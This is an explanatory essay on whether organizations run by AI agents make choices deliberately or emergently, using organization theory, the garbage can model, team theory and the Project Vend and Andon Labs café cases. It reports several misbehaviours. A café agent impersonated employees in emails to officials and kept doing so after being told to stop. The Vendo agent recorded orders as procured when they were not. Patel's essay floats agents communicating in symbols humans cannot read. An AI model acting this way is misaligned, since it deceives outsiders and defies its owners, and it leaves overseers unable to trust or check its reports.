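# Do AI agents make an organization's choices more deliberate or more emergent?

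## What makes an organization's choice deliberate or emergent?

Organization theorists describe the choices that people make together in firms, ministries and hospitals as more or less deliberate. A choice is deliberate when it follows from an objective and a comparison of options that came before it. An emergent choice results from the members' interactions, without any member or plan having set it beforehand. The distinction now matters for AI because companies have begun to put AI agents in charge of small businesses. An AI agent is a language model that receives a role, tools and a task, and acts over many steps. Some people expect an organization of such agents to choose much as one planner would, since its members can share a written objective and log every step. Others expect many fast agents to produce results that nobody intended.

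One small deal can be described as both deliberate and emergent. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in the AI company's San Francisco office that agents ran with help from Andon Labs, a start-up. An agent named Claudius dealt with customers and stock. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, set sales targets and approved financial decisions. An Anthropic engineer asked Claudius for a contract for a large amount of onions in January, at a price fixed in advance.

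Told as the result of a plan, the story starts with the shop's objective. The programmer Willison reproduced the instructions for the shop's first version in *Project Vend*, and they told the agent to generate profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers. A customer then brought an opportunity. Seymour Cash looked up two suppliers, found a bulk onion price of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound from one, took the middle of that range and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65, a baseline of $260. The customer would buy the onions directly in January, and the shop would pay the difference if the price had risen, while the customer would pay it if the price had fallen.

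In the other version, the outcome depended on who was in the conversation. Anthropic mentions no earlier plan to deal in onions. An engineer happened to bring them up, and neither agent saw a problem. Then another employee happened to step in who knew of the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans onion futures contracts, and Seymour Cash cancelled the deal. If that employee had been busy elsewhere, the shop would probably have gone ahead.

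Both versions fit the reported facts. In the first, a different objective or price would have changed the outcome, while in the second, different people in the channel would have.

### One mind, or many members

The first version treats the shop as a unitary rational actor, meaning one mind with consistent goals that picks the best option it knows of. The political scientist Graham Allison gave the standard definition in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969), which was about governments. He assigned this actor one set of goals, one set of perceived options and one estimate of the consequences of each option. In symbols, if A is the set of options, c(a) the consequences the actor expects from option a, and U the value it places on consequences, the actor picks the a in A for which U(c(a)) is highest. If the sales staff and the finance staff value different things,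 see different options, or expect different consequences, the organization has no single maximum to pick. Allison noted that economists use the same model for the rational entrepreneur in their theories of the firm, so it applies to shops as well as governments.

Allison's main example is the American blockade of Cuba in October 1962. President Kennedy told a committee to set other work aside and survey every course of action. The committee weighed six options: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Castro, invasion, an air strike and a blockade. The air strike lost its appeal when the Air Force could not guarantee destroying all the missiles. One participant recalled that the members took part as individuals representing the President, not their departments. Allison picked the case because it is about as deliberate as a large organization's choice gets. He then explained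 the same blockade in two other ways, as the output of large organizations following their routines and as the outcome of bargaining among officials with different aims.

Graham Allison compared explaining a government's actions to watching chess on a screen that shows only the moves. The moves could come from one player with a plan, which is what the viewer will assume, but they could also come from a loose alliance of organizations, each moving its own pieces by routine, or from several players who bargain over every move.

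The single-planner model is risky because its users see an action and infer an aim for which it was the best means. When a prediction fails, they can blame a mistake by the actor. The onion contract contained no fee or mark-up, though profit is the obvious aim to infer from it. At either end of the supplier's price range, one side would owe the other 15 cents a pound, or $60 on 400 pounds, so if prices were as likely to rise as to fall, the shop could expect to earn nothing. One of Seymour Cash's own rules, in a message to Claudius, forbade pricing below a 50% margin. A tidy calculation in a message is therefore weak evidence that the calculation served the plan.

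Allison expanded the argument in his 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*, which has drawn heavy criticism. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the logic of all three models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. The historian Bernstein argued in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that even the revised 1999 edition fails to explain the crisis. However well or poorly the unitary actor explains what governments do, it is still useful as the end point of a scale.

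In management research, Mintzberg and Waters (1985) proposed that real strategies lie on a continuum from deliberate to emergent. They named eight types: planned, entrepreneurial, ideological, umbrella, process, unconnected, consensus and imposed. A planned strategy, with written intentions and close control, is near the deliberate end. In an umbrella strategy, leaders set limits and members act as they see fit within them. In a consensus strategy, members move toward a common pattern that no leader set.

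A strategy is a pattern across many decisions, so the scale needs some adapting to fit a single purchase. A choice is more deliberate when someone intended it more precisely beforehand, more of the organization's members shared that intention, and the outcome matched it more closely. Most choices fall between the two ends. For example, a manager sets the budget and approves a list of suppliers, but the clerk's order depends on which supplier answers the phone. The onion deal also falls in between, because the shop intended to make money but had no specific intention to trade onions. The garbage can model of 1972 describes choices near the emergent end, which result from when problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice meet.

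### How agents form an organization

Claudius and Seymour Cash were separate instances of the same underlying model. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own history and its own context (the text the model can take into account at a given moment). Different instructions made one a shopkeeper and the other a chief executive. Two agents can therefore have identical training but different information at the same time.

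A manager agent, which engineers often call an orchestrator, divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines the results. Seymour Cash did only some of that. Andon Labs' later shops and cafés come closer. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a lead agent there above sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics, though the account rests largely on the company's chief executive, Lukas Petersson. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) discusses a design in which the orchestrator gives tasks to workers such as a planner, a retriever and a verifier.

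An agent-run organization is a group of AI agents with different roles that communicate and work toward an assigned goal, with few or no human members. For now, such an organization realistically still needs a few people. Claudius, for example, had no access to a payment system and had to go to a human before each purchase, and people delivered the goods and stacked the shelves.

The agents hand work to one another in writing. Claudius reported to Seymour Cash in a Slack channel that Anthropic had created for the two agents. Software teams also use tickets, which are entries in a shared queue that describe a piece of work, who has it and whether it is finished. An agent can take the next open ticket without ever having messaged the agent that wrote it. Shared files and databases are even less direct. The shop's inventory system showed Claudius what it had paid for each item, and a customer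 database held orders, suppliers and deliveries.

These channels matter because an instance can act only on its training and what reaches its context. Members of an organization can therefore share a goal but act on different information about its past. At a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in April 2026, an agent nicknamed Mona, running on Google's Gemini model, oversaw almost everything from hiring to inventory, while human baristas made the coffee (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The agent kept ordering supplies that the café did not need. Petersson said this was probably because earlier orders had dropped out of its context, so it chose as if it had never placed them.

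### Three questions about one choice

People tend to use the word "planned" to cover three questions about a choice: whether it followed from a prior objective, whether it served that objective, and whether anyone can work out afterwards what caused it. It helps to ask these separately because the answers often differ.

The café's AI agent ordered canned tomatoes in pursuit of an objective, but the order did not serve that objective. Andon Labs had told the agent to run the café profitably, be friendly and work out the operational details, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, so the agent ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones, according to an Andon Labs post quoted in Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. Canned tomatoes keep longer, but the café needed tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, and Daily Sabah noted that none of its dishes used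 canned ones. The order was partly deliberate because the agent had an objective and chose a means of solving a problem. A fully deliberate choice would also have compared the cans with smaller, more frequent orders of fresh tomatoes.

The reverse happened at *Fortune* magazine. About 25 of its editors and reporters asked another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to procure items for people attending a conference. Dozens of requests arrived at once. Lichtenberg reports that the agent lost track of several orders, recorded items as procured when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before the event. The goods arrived barely in time. The bulk order served the goal, but it resulted more from the pile-up of requests than from any plan. Anyone who relied on the agent's notes would also have been misled about what happened.

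The third question can stay open even when a plan exists and the goal is met. Anthropic added a chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, to the shop to put pressure on Claudius and stop it from giving goods away. Discounts then fell by about 80%, free items fell by half, and the shop began to make money, but Anthropic concluded that the profits may have come in spite of Seymour Cash. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Over the same phase, Anthropic had also moved to newer models, added tools and made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and the staff had begun to tire of haggling. A trace, the stored record of an agent's messages, tool calls and written reasoning, would not separate these causes by itself. A replay, which runs the same agents again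 from a stored starting point, with or without a change such as removing Seymour Cash, might do better by showing whether the choice recurs.

Whether a choice served "the goal" also depends on whose goal it was. The café's agent emailed the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees because it reasoned that officials would answer a human name faster. When told to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The agent had an objective and a reason for the emails, but the owners had forbidden them, so an organization can be more deliberate without being better behaved.

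### Compared with what?

Any of these businesses looks haphazard compared with Allison's actor, but so would a human purchasing department. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people choose under bounded rationality, meaning that their attention, information and time are limited, so they tend to accept an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March, builds on this idea. It describes the firm as a coalition of managers, shareholders, workers, suppliers and others, whose compromises set the firm's goals. It lists five goals that firms generally hold, concerning production, inventory, market share, sales and profit. These goals conflict. A sales department wants full shelves and a finance department wants little money tied up in stock, so the firm may order a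 quantity that neither would have chosen.

Agent systems are similar enough to such firms to compare, though how similar is open to dispute. In Xian and colleagues' comparison, a user or provider sets an agent system's goals, as management does in a firm, and a specified reward function replaces the contracts that shape members' incentives. They still regard the two as fundamentally different, partly because agents have no bodies or human experience. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, emphasizes the similarities more. It sorts the failures in an existing catalogue of 1,642 execution traces almost perfectly into problems that every goal-oriented organization has to solve. That is a good reason to ask the same questions of both, though, as the paper acknowledges, it doesn't show whether agents solve these problems the way people do.

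The relevant comparison is between an agent-run organization and a real human bureaucracy doing the same work, with its limited attention and conflicting interests. An agent-run shop could fall far short of a perfect planner and still choose more deliberately than the people it replaced. The San Francisco shop and the Stockholm café cannot settle this, because neither had a human-run counterpart with the same budget, suppliers and customers. Petersson has urged large companies to build something close to that, a shadow copy of the firm that an AI runs alongside the original. He wants them to learn how close they are to being replaced, but the arrangement would also show whose purchases followed from a plan.

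## How can an organization make choices that nobody intended?

Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) proposed a well-known answer in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*. They wanted to explain why some organizations keep making decisions without making much progress on the problems those decisions seem to be about, and they relied heavily on seven then-recent studies of universities. People who expect AI agents to act without a plan borrow from the model, but both the model and the evidence for and against it are about people.

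Cohen and colleagues called such places organized anarchies and described three properties they share. Their preferences are problematic, meaning that members have vague and inconsistent aims and often find out what they want by acting. Their technology is unclear, meaning that members don't really understand how the organization gets its results, so they rely on trial and error and on what happened to work before. Participation is fluid because the time people give a matter depends on their other commitments. A university can easily have all three properties. Its professors disagree about its purpose, nobody can say exactly how good research comes about, and the people attending a committee may change from one month to the next. Cohen and colleagues claim that the properties are most conspicuous in public, educational and illegitimate organizations, but that any organization has them in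 part and some of the time.

### Four streams

Allison's unitary actor has a goal, compares its options and chooses. In an organized anarchy, choices don't follow that order, because four things arrive more or less independently of one another.

Problems are anything people inside or outside the organization want dealt with, from pay and status to trouble at home. Solutions are somebody's product, and they often exist before anyone asks for them. In the article's example, people with a computer to offer look for a use for it and may settle on payroll. Participants come and go, and their attendance depends as much on their other commitments as on the matter under discussion. Choice opportunities are occasions when an organization has to produce something it can call a decision, such as signing a contract, hiring someone or spending money.

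A choice opportunity, such as a meeting, is the garbage can into which people dump problems and solutions as they come up. The mix depends on which other cans are available at the time. Suppose a university calls a meeting to appoint a dean, and no other meeting is open that week. The meeting may fill up with parking complaints, a budget dispute and a proposal for new software. If the appointment stalls, the reason may have little to do with the candidates. A month later, when another committee is handling the parking complaints, the same group may appoint the dean in ten minutes.

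### The rules of the simulation

Cohen and colleagues turned this idea into a computer program that measures effort in units of energy. Each participant has some energy to give in each period, and each problem requires a certain amount before the organization can solve it. The program represents all solutions with a single number between 0 and 1, the solution coefficient, which sets how much of the participants' effort counts. At a coefficient of 0.6, one unit of effort gives 0.6 units of effective energy.

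Three assumptions connect the streams. The first is about adding energy. A choice requires the sum of what all the problems attached to it require, and the effective energy that participants spend on it accumulates from period to period. The organization makes the choice as soon as

effective energy spent so far ≥ total requirement of the problems now attached.

The energy a choice still needs is its energy deficit. Under the second assumption, each participant spends energy on only one choice per period, the eligible choice that had the smallest deficit at the end of the previous period. Under the third, the program applies much the same rule to problems, attaching each one to the accessible choice that is closest to a decision. No problem has priority except where the organization's structure gives it better access. Participants don't look ahead or guess what the others will do, and the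 energy they have spent on a choice stays with that choice when they leave it.

An organization that follows these rules can decide in three ways. In a decision by resolution, participants work on a choice until they have solved the problems attached to it. In a decision by oversight, they make a new choice quickly, while the problems are attached to other choices. In a decision by flight, problems hold up a choice until they move to a more attractive one, and the organization can then make the first choice without solving anything. If only some problems leave and the participants solve the rest, the article counts the choice as resolution, which slightly exaggerates how common resolution is.

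Each run has 10 choices, 20 problems, 10 participants and 20 periods. One choice and two problems arrive in each of the first ten periods. Together, the participants have 5.5 units of energy per period, or 110 over the run, which the coefficient of 0.6 reduces to 66 effective units. The net energy load is the energy that all the problems require minus those 66 units. Cohen and colleagues set it at three levels by making every problem require 1.1, 2.2 or 3.3 units. The problems then require 22, 44 or 66 units in total, so the net load is −44 (light), −22 (moderate) or 0 (heavy). Even under heavy load, the organization has just enough energy to solve every problem if it wastes none.

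The access structure determines which problems can reach which choices. With unsegmented access, any problem can go to any choice. With specialized access, each problem can go to only one choice, and each choice takes only two problems. With hierarchical access, important problems can reach many choices, and important choices admit only important problems. The decision structure links participants to choices in the same three patterns. Participants either have equal energy, or the important ones have more or less than the others. Three options on each of the four dimensions give 81 kinds of organization. Cohen and colleagues ran each kind with two arrival orders for choices and two for problems, which makes 324 runs.

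### Two examples by hand

Suppose two participants each have 0.55 units of energy, which the coefficient of 0.6 reduces to 0.33 effective units per period. They work on choice A, which holds one problem that requires 2.2 units. After two periods they have spent 1.32 units and need 0.88 more. If nothing else happened, they would reach 2.64 units in the fourth period and decide by resolution.

Now let choice B open at the start of the third period. Under the code in the article's appendix, the problem stays at choice A, so the organization does not make choice A by flight. The program gives every new choice a provisional requirement of 1.1 units before anything attaches to it. For the problem, the deficit is 0.88 at A and 1.1 + 2.2 = 3.3 at B, so it stays. For the participants, the deficit is 0.88 at A and 1.1 − 0.33 = 0.77 at B, so both of them move. The program then recalculates B's requirement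 from the problems attached to it. There are none, so the requirement is zero and the organization makes choice B at once, by oversight. The participants return to A in the fourth period and solve the problem in the fifth, one period late.

Flight requires more problems on a choice. Suppose two such problems are attached to choice A, so that it requires 4.4 units, and choice B opens in the second period. By then the participants have spent 0.66 units on A, which still needs 3.74. For each problem, the program compares that 3.74 with 3.3 for B and moves the problem to B. For the participants, it compares 3.74 with 0.77 and moves them too. With both problems gone, A requires nothing and has 0.66 units behind it, so the organization makes choice A by flight.

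Both problems and the same two participants are now attached to choice B, which is 3.74 units short at the end of the period. If choice C opens next, everyone moves again and the numbers are the same. As long as a new choice opens in every period, the two participants work all the time and the organization makes one choice per period, but both problems remain, even though nobody intends to avoid them. If everything had stayed with choice A, the participants would have solved both problems in the seventh period.

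### What the runs produced

Across all 324 runs, 40% of the choices that organizations made resolved problems. The rest were flight or oversight. On average, an organization left only 1.0 of its 10 choices unmade, but 12.3 of its 20 problems unsolved. The share of choices that resolved problems varied a great deal with load and access:

| Load | Unsegmented access | Hierarchical access | Specialized access | All |
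|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Moderate | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Heavy | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| All | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Specialized access more than doubles the share compared with unsegmented access, because problems that can go to only one choice cannot move to another. But problems also spend more time without any choice to attach to, and in most cases the organization takes longer to decide. The combination of unsegmented access and specialized decisions is the most stable as load changes, but an organization with this structure makes almost every choice put before it while solving almost no problems.

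Cohen and colleagues wrote that a heavier load generally means more flight and oversight. This holds from light to moderate load, where resolution's share of choices falls from 0.55 to 0.30, but under heavy load the share rises to 0.36. The rise comes entirely from organizations with unsegmented access, where the share drops from 0.38 to 0.04 and then recovers to 0.35. Under the other two access structures, it falls steadily. *Garbage can model Excel reconstruction*, a rebuilt version of the original program in an online library of models, reports unstable behaviour under heavy load when the access and decision structures are both unsegmented. The recovery may therefore be a quirk of these particular numbers rather than a finding about overworked organizations.

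The article's application to colleges is the clearest example of how sharp the effect of load can be. Under its assumptions, a small, rich college in good times has a light load and no restrictions on which choices people and problems can go to. One choice and two problems arrive per period. The two problems require 2.2 units and the ten participants supply 3.3, so the college solves both immediately in each of the ten periods and makes all its choices by resolution.

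When money first becomes short, each problem requires 2.2 units of energy, so the pair now needs 4.4. That is more than the participants can supply in one period, and by the next period another choice and two more problems have arrived. The share of choices made by resolution falls from 100% to zero. The total number of periods that problems are attached to choices rises from 0 to 310, the maximum possible, because every problem stays attached and unsolved from its arrival to the end (2 × (20 + 19 + … + 11) = 310). The college has 66 units of effective energy and needs only 44, but it fails because of where and when its members use that energy.

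The same small, rich college contradicts one of the article's general conclusions. Cohen and colleagues wrote that they never observed a structure that kept down both the time problems spend attached to choices and the time they spend waiting for one. At this college, both are zero under light load. The conclusion holds only if a good structure must also keep both low under a heavier load.

Important choices were less likely to resolve problems than unimportant ones. In organizations with a hierarchy of access or decisions, members made 86% of early-arriving important choices without resolving problems (by flight or oversight), compared with 54% of early-arriving unimportant ones. The article links this to how important choices in complex organizations often seem to just happen. But part of the result follows from the set-up. Under hierarchical access, only two of the 20 problems can reach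 the most important choice, while all 20 can reach the least important one. If neither of the two has arrived yet, the organization will make the most important choice with no problem attached.

For large, rich universities, the model predicts a recovery that no one brings about. The share of choices made by resolution falls from 68% to 21% when money becomes short, then rises to 65% later in the bad times, mainly because the load lightens again. Cohen and colleagues joked that magazines of the next decade would credit some President X with having guided university Y to peace and progress. That would be the mistake Allison warned of, inferring a plan from an outcome. The prediction depends on many assumptions about how money affects universities, as Cohen and colleagues admit.

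### Does the program match the theory?

Two of the three properties of organized anarchies hardly appear in the program. It has no variable for what a participant wants, so preferences cannot conflict, and it represents unclear technology only as a constant, 0.6. It also has no options to choose between, so it determines when an organization makes a choice and which problems that choice solves, but not which candidate the organization hires or which contract it signs. A choice by oversight could still be a good one, and a choice by resolution needn't be deliberate, since the participants in the first example solved their problem without comparing any options.

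Bendor, Moe and Shotts made the most severe criticism in *Recycling the Garbage Can* (2001). They reran the original program and found that its participants move in lockstep, whereas in the verbal theory they come and go fluidly. They concluded that the simulation and the theory are incompatible, that later work had made many of the problems worse, and that the theory needed a fundamental overhaul.

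In the second worked example, participants move in lockstep because decisions are unsegmented and everyone has equal energy. They all see the same deficits and follow the same rule, so they all go to the same choice. The original article describes participants and problems following each other from choice to choice, and compares this to the feeling of always working on the same problems in slightly different settings. But participants who all move together are a poor model of chance meetings between people who have other things to do. The outcome is still emergent, since no member planned it, but it comes from herding, and organizations in which people spread out might do much better.

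Johan Olsen replied the same year that his critics' proposal for rescuing the theory was alien to the spirit of the work, and that their idea of valuable political science was too narrow. Even if he was right, the participants in the program still move together, so his reply defends the garbage can as a way of looking at organizations better than it defends the figures in the 1972 tables.

Inamizu (2006), in *Re-examination of “garbage can model” using multi agent simulator*, rebuilt the model to make the moves visible and reached a similar conclusion about the unsegmented case, where anyone can attend anything. In that case, participants, and sometimes problems, moved together and their combinations did not change. Decisions depended on timing under the hierarchical structure, the opposite of what earlier studies had assumed. The model's well-known account of shifting combinations may therefore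 fit an organization with ranks and restrictions better than an unsegmented one.

Oddly, the code also makes choices that have no problems and no participants, because it tests only whether the energy spent is at least the energy required, and in that case both are zero. Calling such a choice a decision stretches the meaning of the word. The program's ten summary statistics do not distinguish between resolution, oversight and flight, so anyone who wants to check the 40% has to work it out from the histories of the runs.

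Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, tried to build the model that the verbal theory describes. They attributed the gap between the theory and the original program to the computing technology of the early 1970s. They pointed out that the constant coefficient in the original amounts to a single solution that the organization uses for every decision. Their model instead has a separate population of solutions, each with its own efficiency. They also reclassified flight. In their view, passing a problem on to another occasion or a colleague is not itself a decision, but it may allow a decision on whatever remains. If nothing remains, that decision is an oversight. A few of the original conclusions turned out to be artefacts of the 1972 program, but the basic insights held over a wide range of settings. This is good evidence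 that the insights don't depend on lockstep or on the original Fortran code. It is weaker evidence about organizations, because both versions are simulations based on the same verbal theory.

### People in the place of the program

In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012) tested the rules on 64 people in Odense and Venice, split into 16 groups of four. Each group played ten rounds of a smaller version of the model, with 8 choices, 16 problems and 10 periods. In every period, each person picked one choice to work on, without knowing what the other three would pick. A screen showed how much effort each choice needed and how much the group had already spent on it. Anyone could work on any choice, but problems had hierarchical access, and the computer moved them from choice to choice. Each person received 7 euros and a chance of winning 14 more. That chance grew with the number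 of problems the group solved.

Knudsen and colleagues compared the groups with simulated participants who followed the 1972 rule and with others who moved at random:

| Average per round | People | Original rule | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 16) | 2.98 | 2.64 | 6.04 |
| Choices made (of 8) | 6.31 | 5.82 | 6.78 |
| Choices by flight or oversight | 62% | 60% | 42% |

The results for people closely match those for the original rule, especially in the last row. Everyone in a group had the same goal and the same reason to pursue it, so conflicting preferences, the first property of an organized anarchy, were absent. Most choices still solved nothing, which shows that garbage can results do not require inconsistent goals. It seems to be enough that people have to divide their effort without knowing what the others will do, while problems move around.

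The match is weaker evidence for the rule itself. When people had an alternative, they went to the choice with the smallest deficit 57% of the time and to the one with the largest deficit 34% of the time. Knudsen and colleagues give a random benchmark of 48%, apparently the share of moves that would fit the rule by chance, so the rule predicts people's moves only modestly better than guessing. The simulated figures are also averages over many arrival orders, whereas the human groups met a single order ten times. The computer moved the problems by the model's own rule, so the experiment did not test that half of the mechanism. People's moves still affected the results, since replacing them with random moves reduced flight and oversight to 42%.

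Random moves solved twice as many problems as people did, which fits the lockstep criticism. When participants all go for the easiest choice, they finish choices that have few or no problems attached and neglect the difficult ones, while random movers spread out. In further simulations, groups solved more problems when more of their members always went for the hardest choice. The human groups solved about as many problems in their last rounds as in their first, despite the practice. In interviews, members of unsuccessful groups said that changing their approach had confused the others and set off further changes.

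Unplanned single choices can still add up to a predictable pattern. *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory* (Bendor and Shotts, 2012) presents three new models in which people have preferences, limited attention and a tendency to make errors. Behaviour in these models can be quite chaotic in the short run, but over many choices the patterns depend in fairly intuitive ways on how much members disagree, what they pay attention to and how often they err. In one of the models, a non-trivial order in time arises by itself, but only if the members' preferences already supply some intentional order. Members' aims can therefore still shape a garbage can process of this kind, and an observer who knew those aims could forecast a good deal about the organization, though not any particular choice.

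### How much it explains in human organizations

There is little evidence for the theory from real organizations. Cohen and colleagues said their original application to universities had some face validity, but they had built the model from studies of universities, so the resemblance is not an independent test. Many later field studies have used the theory to interpret organizations' behaviour, but a researcher who looks for problems, solutions and people that met by accident will find some in nearly any organization. Knudsen and colleagues noted that researchers have rarely challenged the theory with evidence, and that its verbal version is compatible with so many kinds of behaviour that it predicts little.

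When Inamizu showed the rebuilt simulation to a manager, it came out that people in the manager's firm moved together much as the simulated participants did. A 1976 case study also suggested that decisions under a hierarchy can depend on timing. These are only two examples, and a manager who has just watched a simulation is likely to find something familiar in it.

The broadest data are from Japan. Takahashi (2023), in *On the "yarisugoshi" phenomenon*, reviews thirty years of questionnaires about situations in which decisions by flight occur. *Yarisugoshi* means roughly letting something pass. Businesspeople at first denied that it existed, but the surveys found it in every organization and occupation, and about half of all people experience it. It tends to occur when burdens increase, as one would expect from the garbage can model, and it helps to prevent breakdowns when people are overloaded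 or have incompetent supervisors. Flight may thus be useful to an organization that cannot deal with everything. But the surveys don't show that half of all decisions are made this way, only that about half of people have met such a situation, and Takahashi grants that the phenomenon is interesting even if it has nothing to do with the model.

None of these studies followed a real organization's choices and counted how many it made by resolution, oversight and flight. The 40% from 1972 cannot substitute for such a count because it is an equally weighted average over 81 invented organizations, and a different selection of loads and structures would have produced a different average. The laboratory figure of 62% also comes from one set of rules, which the experimenters chose because they made coordination difficult. The evidence does show that people with a common goal and adequate information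 can make most of their choices without solving a problem. According to the 1972 article, its theory describes a portion of what almost any organization does, but the size of that portion is still unknown.

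## Why might AI agents make an organization act like a single planner?

The volunteers in Odense and Venice shared a goal, but each had to choose without knowing what the other three would do, and most of their choices solved nothing. AI agents might avoid this problem, because a company can copy an agent, along with everything it knows, at little cost. Some people therefore expect an agent-run organization to choose much as a single planner would. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the fullest statement of this view in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

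Patel writes about a future in which AI systems can do basically anything a human can. He says the essay is not a forecast about GPT-5, the next big model at the time. The mishaps of today's AI-run shops and cafés are therefore weak evidence against him, and his essay is equally weak evidence about the agents that companies use now. He is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how firms of such future systems will work, but that estimate includes his predictions about how large the firms will grow and how they will evolve, so he may be more confident of the single-planner part alone.

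### Four premises

The case for a single planner has four premises, and each would remove a familiar failing of human bureaucracies.

The first reason is that copies share one objective, which would remove divergent interests. In human organizations, divergent interests create what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an owner, relies on an agent (here, anyone who acts for someone else), such as an employee, who has other aims and whose work the principal can't fully observe. Suppose a sales call would bring the firm $100, but the salesperson would earn only a $20 commission for effort they value at $30. The salesperson will skip the call and may report that the customer was out. The owner can raise the commission or check up on the calls, but both cost money. Groves (1973) noted in *Incentives in Teams* that employees far down a hierarchy may also pursue other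 objectives when the leaders cannot monitor them. Patel expects the problem to disappear inside an automated firm, because its workers would be copies that care about the firm's profits and have the judgment to see what matters most.

The second premise is that a copied manager can attend to everything. Patel's example is Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees and hundreds of products. An AI version of him could replace all 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself. The copies could set every product's strategy, review every code change and answer every customer, which would make the company much more "the product of a single mind".

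The third premise is that the firm can merge what its AI copies learn. A human chief executive depends on filtered reports. If a report passes through five levels and each level keeps 80% of the important information, about a third of that information reaches the top. Patel imagines a central AI, which he calls mega-Sundar, that repeatedly sends out specialized copies and absorbs what they learn. It might absorb this through written summaries, through the numbers a model uses internally to represent meaning, or through direct changes to its own weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

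The fourth premise is that agents write out their plans before they act. Human managers never put much of their plans into words, so colleagues cannot check those parts or carry them out in the manager's absence. When an agent writes out its plan, other instances can read and follow it. Before trying to buy eBay, Patel's central AI would also simulate how regulators and the market might respond over three years, then evaluate a thousand alternative strategies. An organization that made decisions this way would be very close to Allison's unitary actor.

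The third and fourth premises partly conflict. If copies exchange their internal numbers directly, as Patel expects, they may misunderstand each other less, but nobody else can read the plan. In a footnote, he raises the possibility that firms may prefer agents to communicate in separate symbols, because compressing a thought makes it more useful, though the symbols need not resemble human language. Separately, even a plan in plain English might not reveal why an agent acted.

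The first premise also requires more than copying an agent, because two copies can have different goals if their instructions differ, as those of Claudius and Seymour Cash did. If a company tells every copy to maximize its own department's results, the sales and finance copies will disagree about how much stock to hold, just as the departments do in Cyert and March's human firm. To get a single planner, the owner has to give every copy the same company-wide objective and give that objective priority over the department's targets.

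### A shared goal with separate information

Economists have a theory of what organizations can achieve when all their members want the same thing. Jacob Marschak began it in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), and he and Roy Radner developed it in a 1972 book. In an entry for a dictionary of economics, Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs, but who control different decisions and may base them on different information. Real firms are a poor fit for the first part of this definition, common interests and beliefs. Copies of one model with one objective would fit it much better, so the theory may suit agent-run organizations better than the human ones economists wrote it for.

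Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, set out the general problem. The members know how likely each state of the world is, but each observes only part of the actual state. The team has to choose a decision rule for every member in advance, so that the rules together give the best expected result. In symbols, if member *i* observes sᵢ and follows the rule dᵢ, the team chooses d₁, …, dₙ to maximize

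E[u(d₁(s₁), …, dₙ(sₙ), s)],

where s is the full state of the world and u is the goal that all members share. The difficulty is that each rule can use only what its own member knows.

For example, suppose one agent in a shop sees whether demand is high or low, and another sees whether the stockroom is full or empty. Demand and stock are independent, and each state has probability 1/2. The shop can run a promotion if the first agent advertises and the second prepares the goods. If both act, the shop gains 10 when demand is high and the stockroom is full, and loses 6 otherwise. If only one acts, the shop loses 2. If neither acts, it gains and loses nothing.

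| Demand | Stock | Both agents know everything | Each knows only its own part | The first agent always advertises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Full | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| High | Empty | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Low | Full | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Low | Empty | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Average | | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

With full information, the agents act only when both conditions are good, which happens a quarter of the time, so the shop earns 2.5 on average. With separate information, the best pair of rules is for each agent to act whenever its own signal is good, and the average falls to 1.5. The shop loses 1.0 even though its agents have the same goal, so they should share their information only if that costs less than 1.0. If the first agent reports demand to the second but hears nothing back, the shop recovers half of the loss, because the second agent never acts by mistake but the first still advertises when the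 stockroom is empty.

Under the best rule for agents with separate information, one agent acts alone half the time, and the shop loses money each time. The shop chose this rule deliberately. It compared the possible rules beforehand and accepted these losses to catch the good days. Anyone watching would still see two colleagues who keep failing to coordinate. An organization can therefore look disorderly from outside while its members carry out the best plan they have.

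The last column shows how the same shop does when the agents' interests diverge. The first agent is now a human on commission who advertises whether or not demand is high. The second can do no better than to prepare the goods whenever the stockroom is full, and the average payoff drops to zero. Talking doesn't help, because the person on commission would always report high demand. In a team, each member can believe what the other reports, so free communication raises the average to 2.5. The payoffs are invented, and with other numbers separate information could easily lower the average more than divergent interests do. But the comparison supports Patel in one respect, because a shared goal also makes the messages credible.

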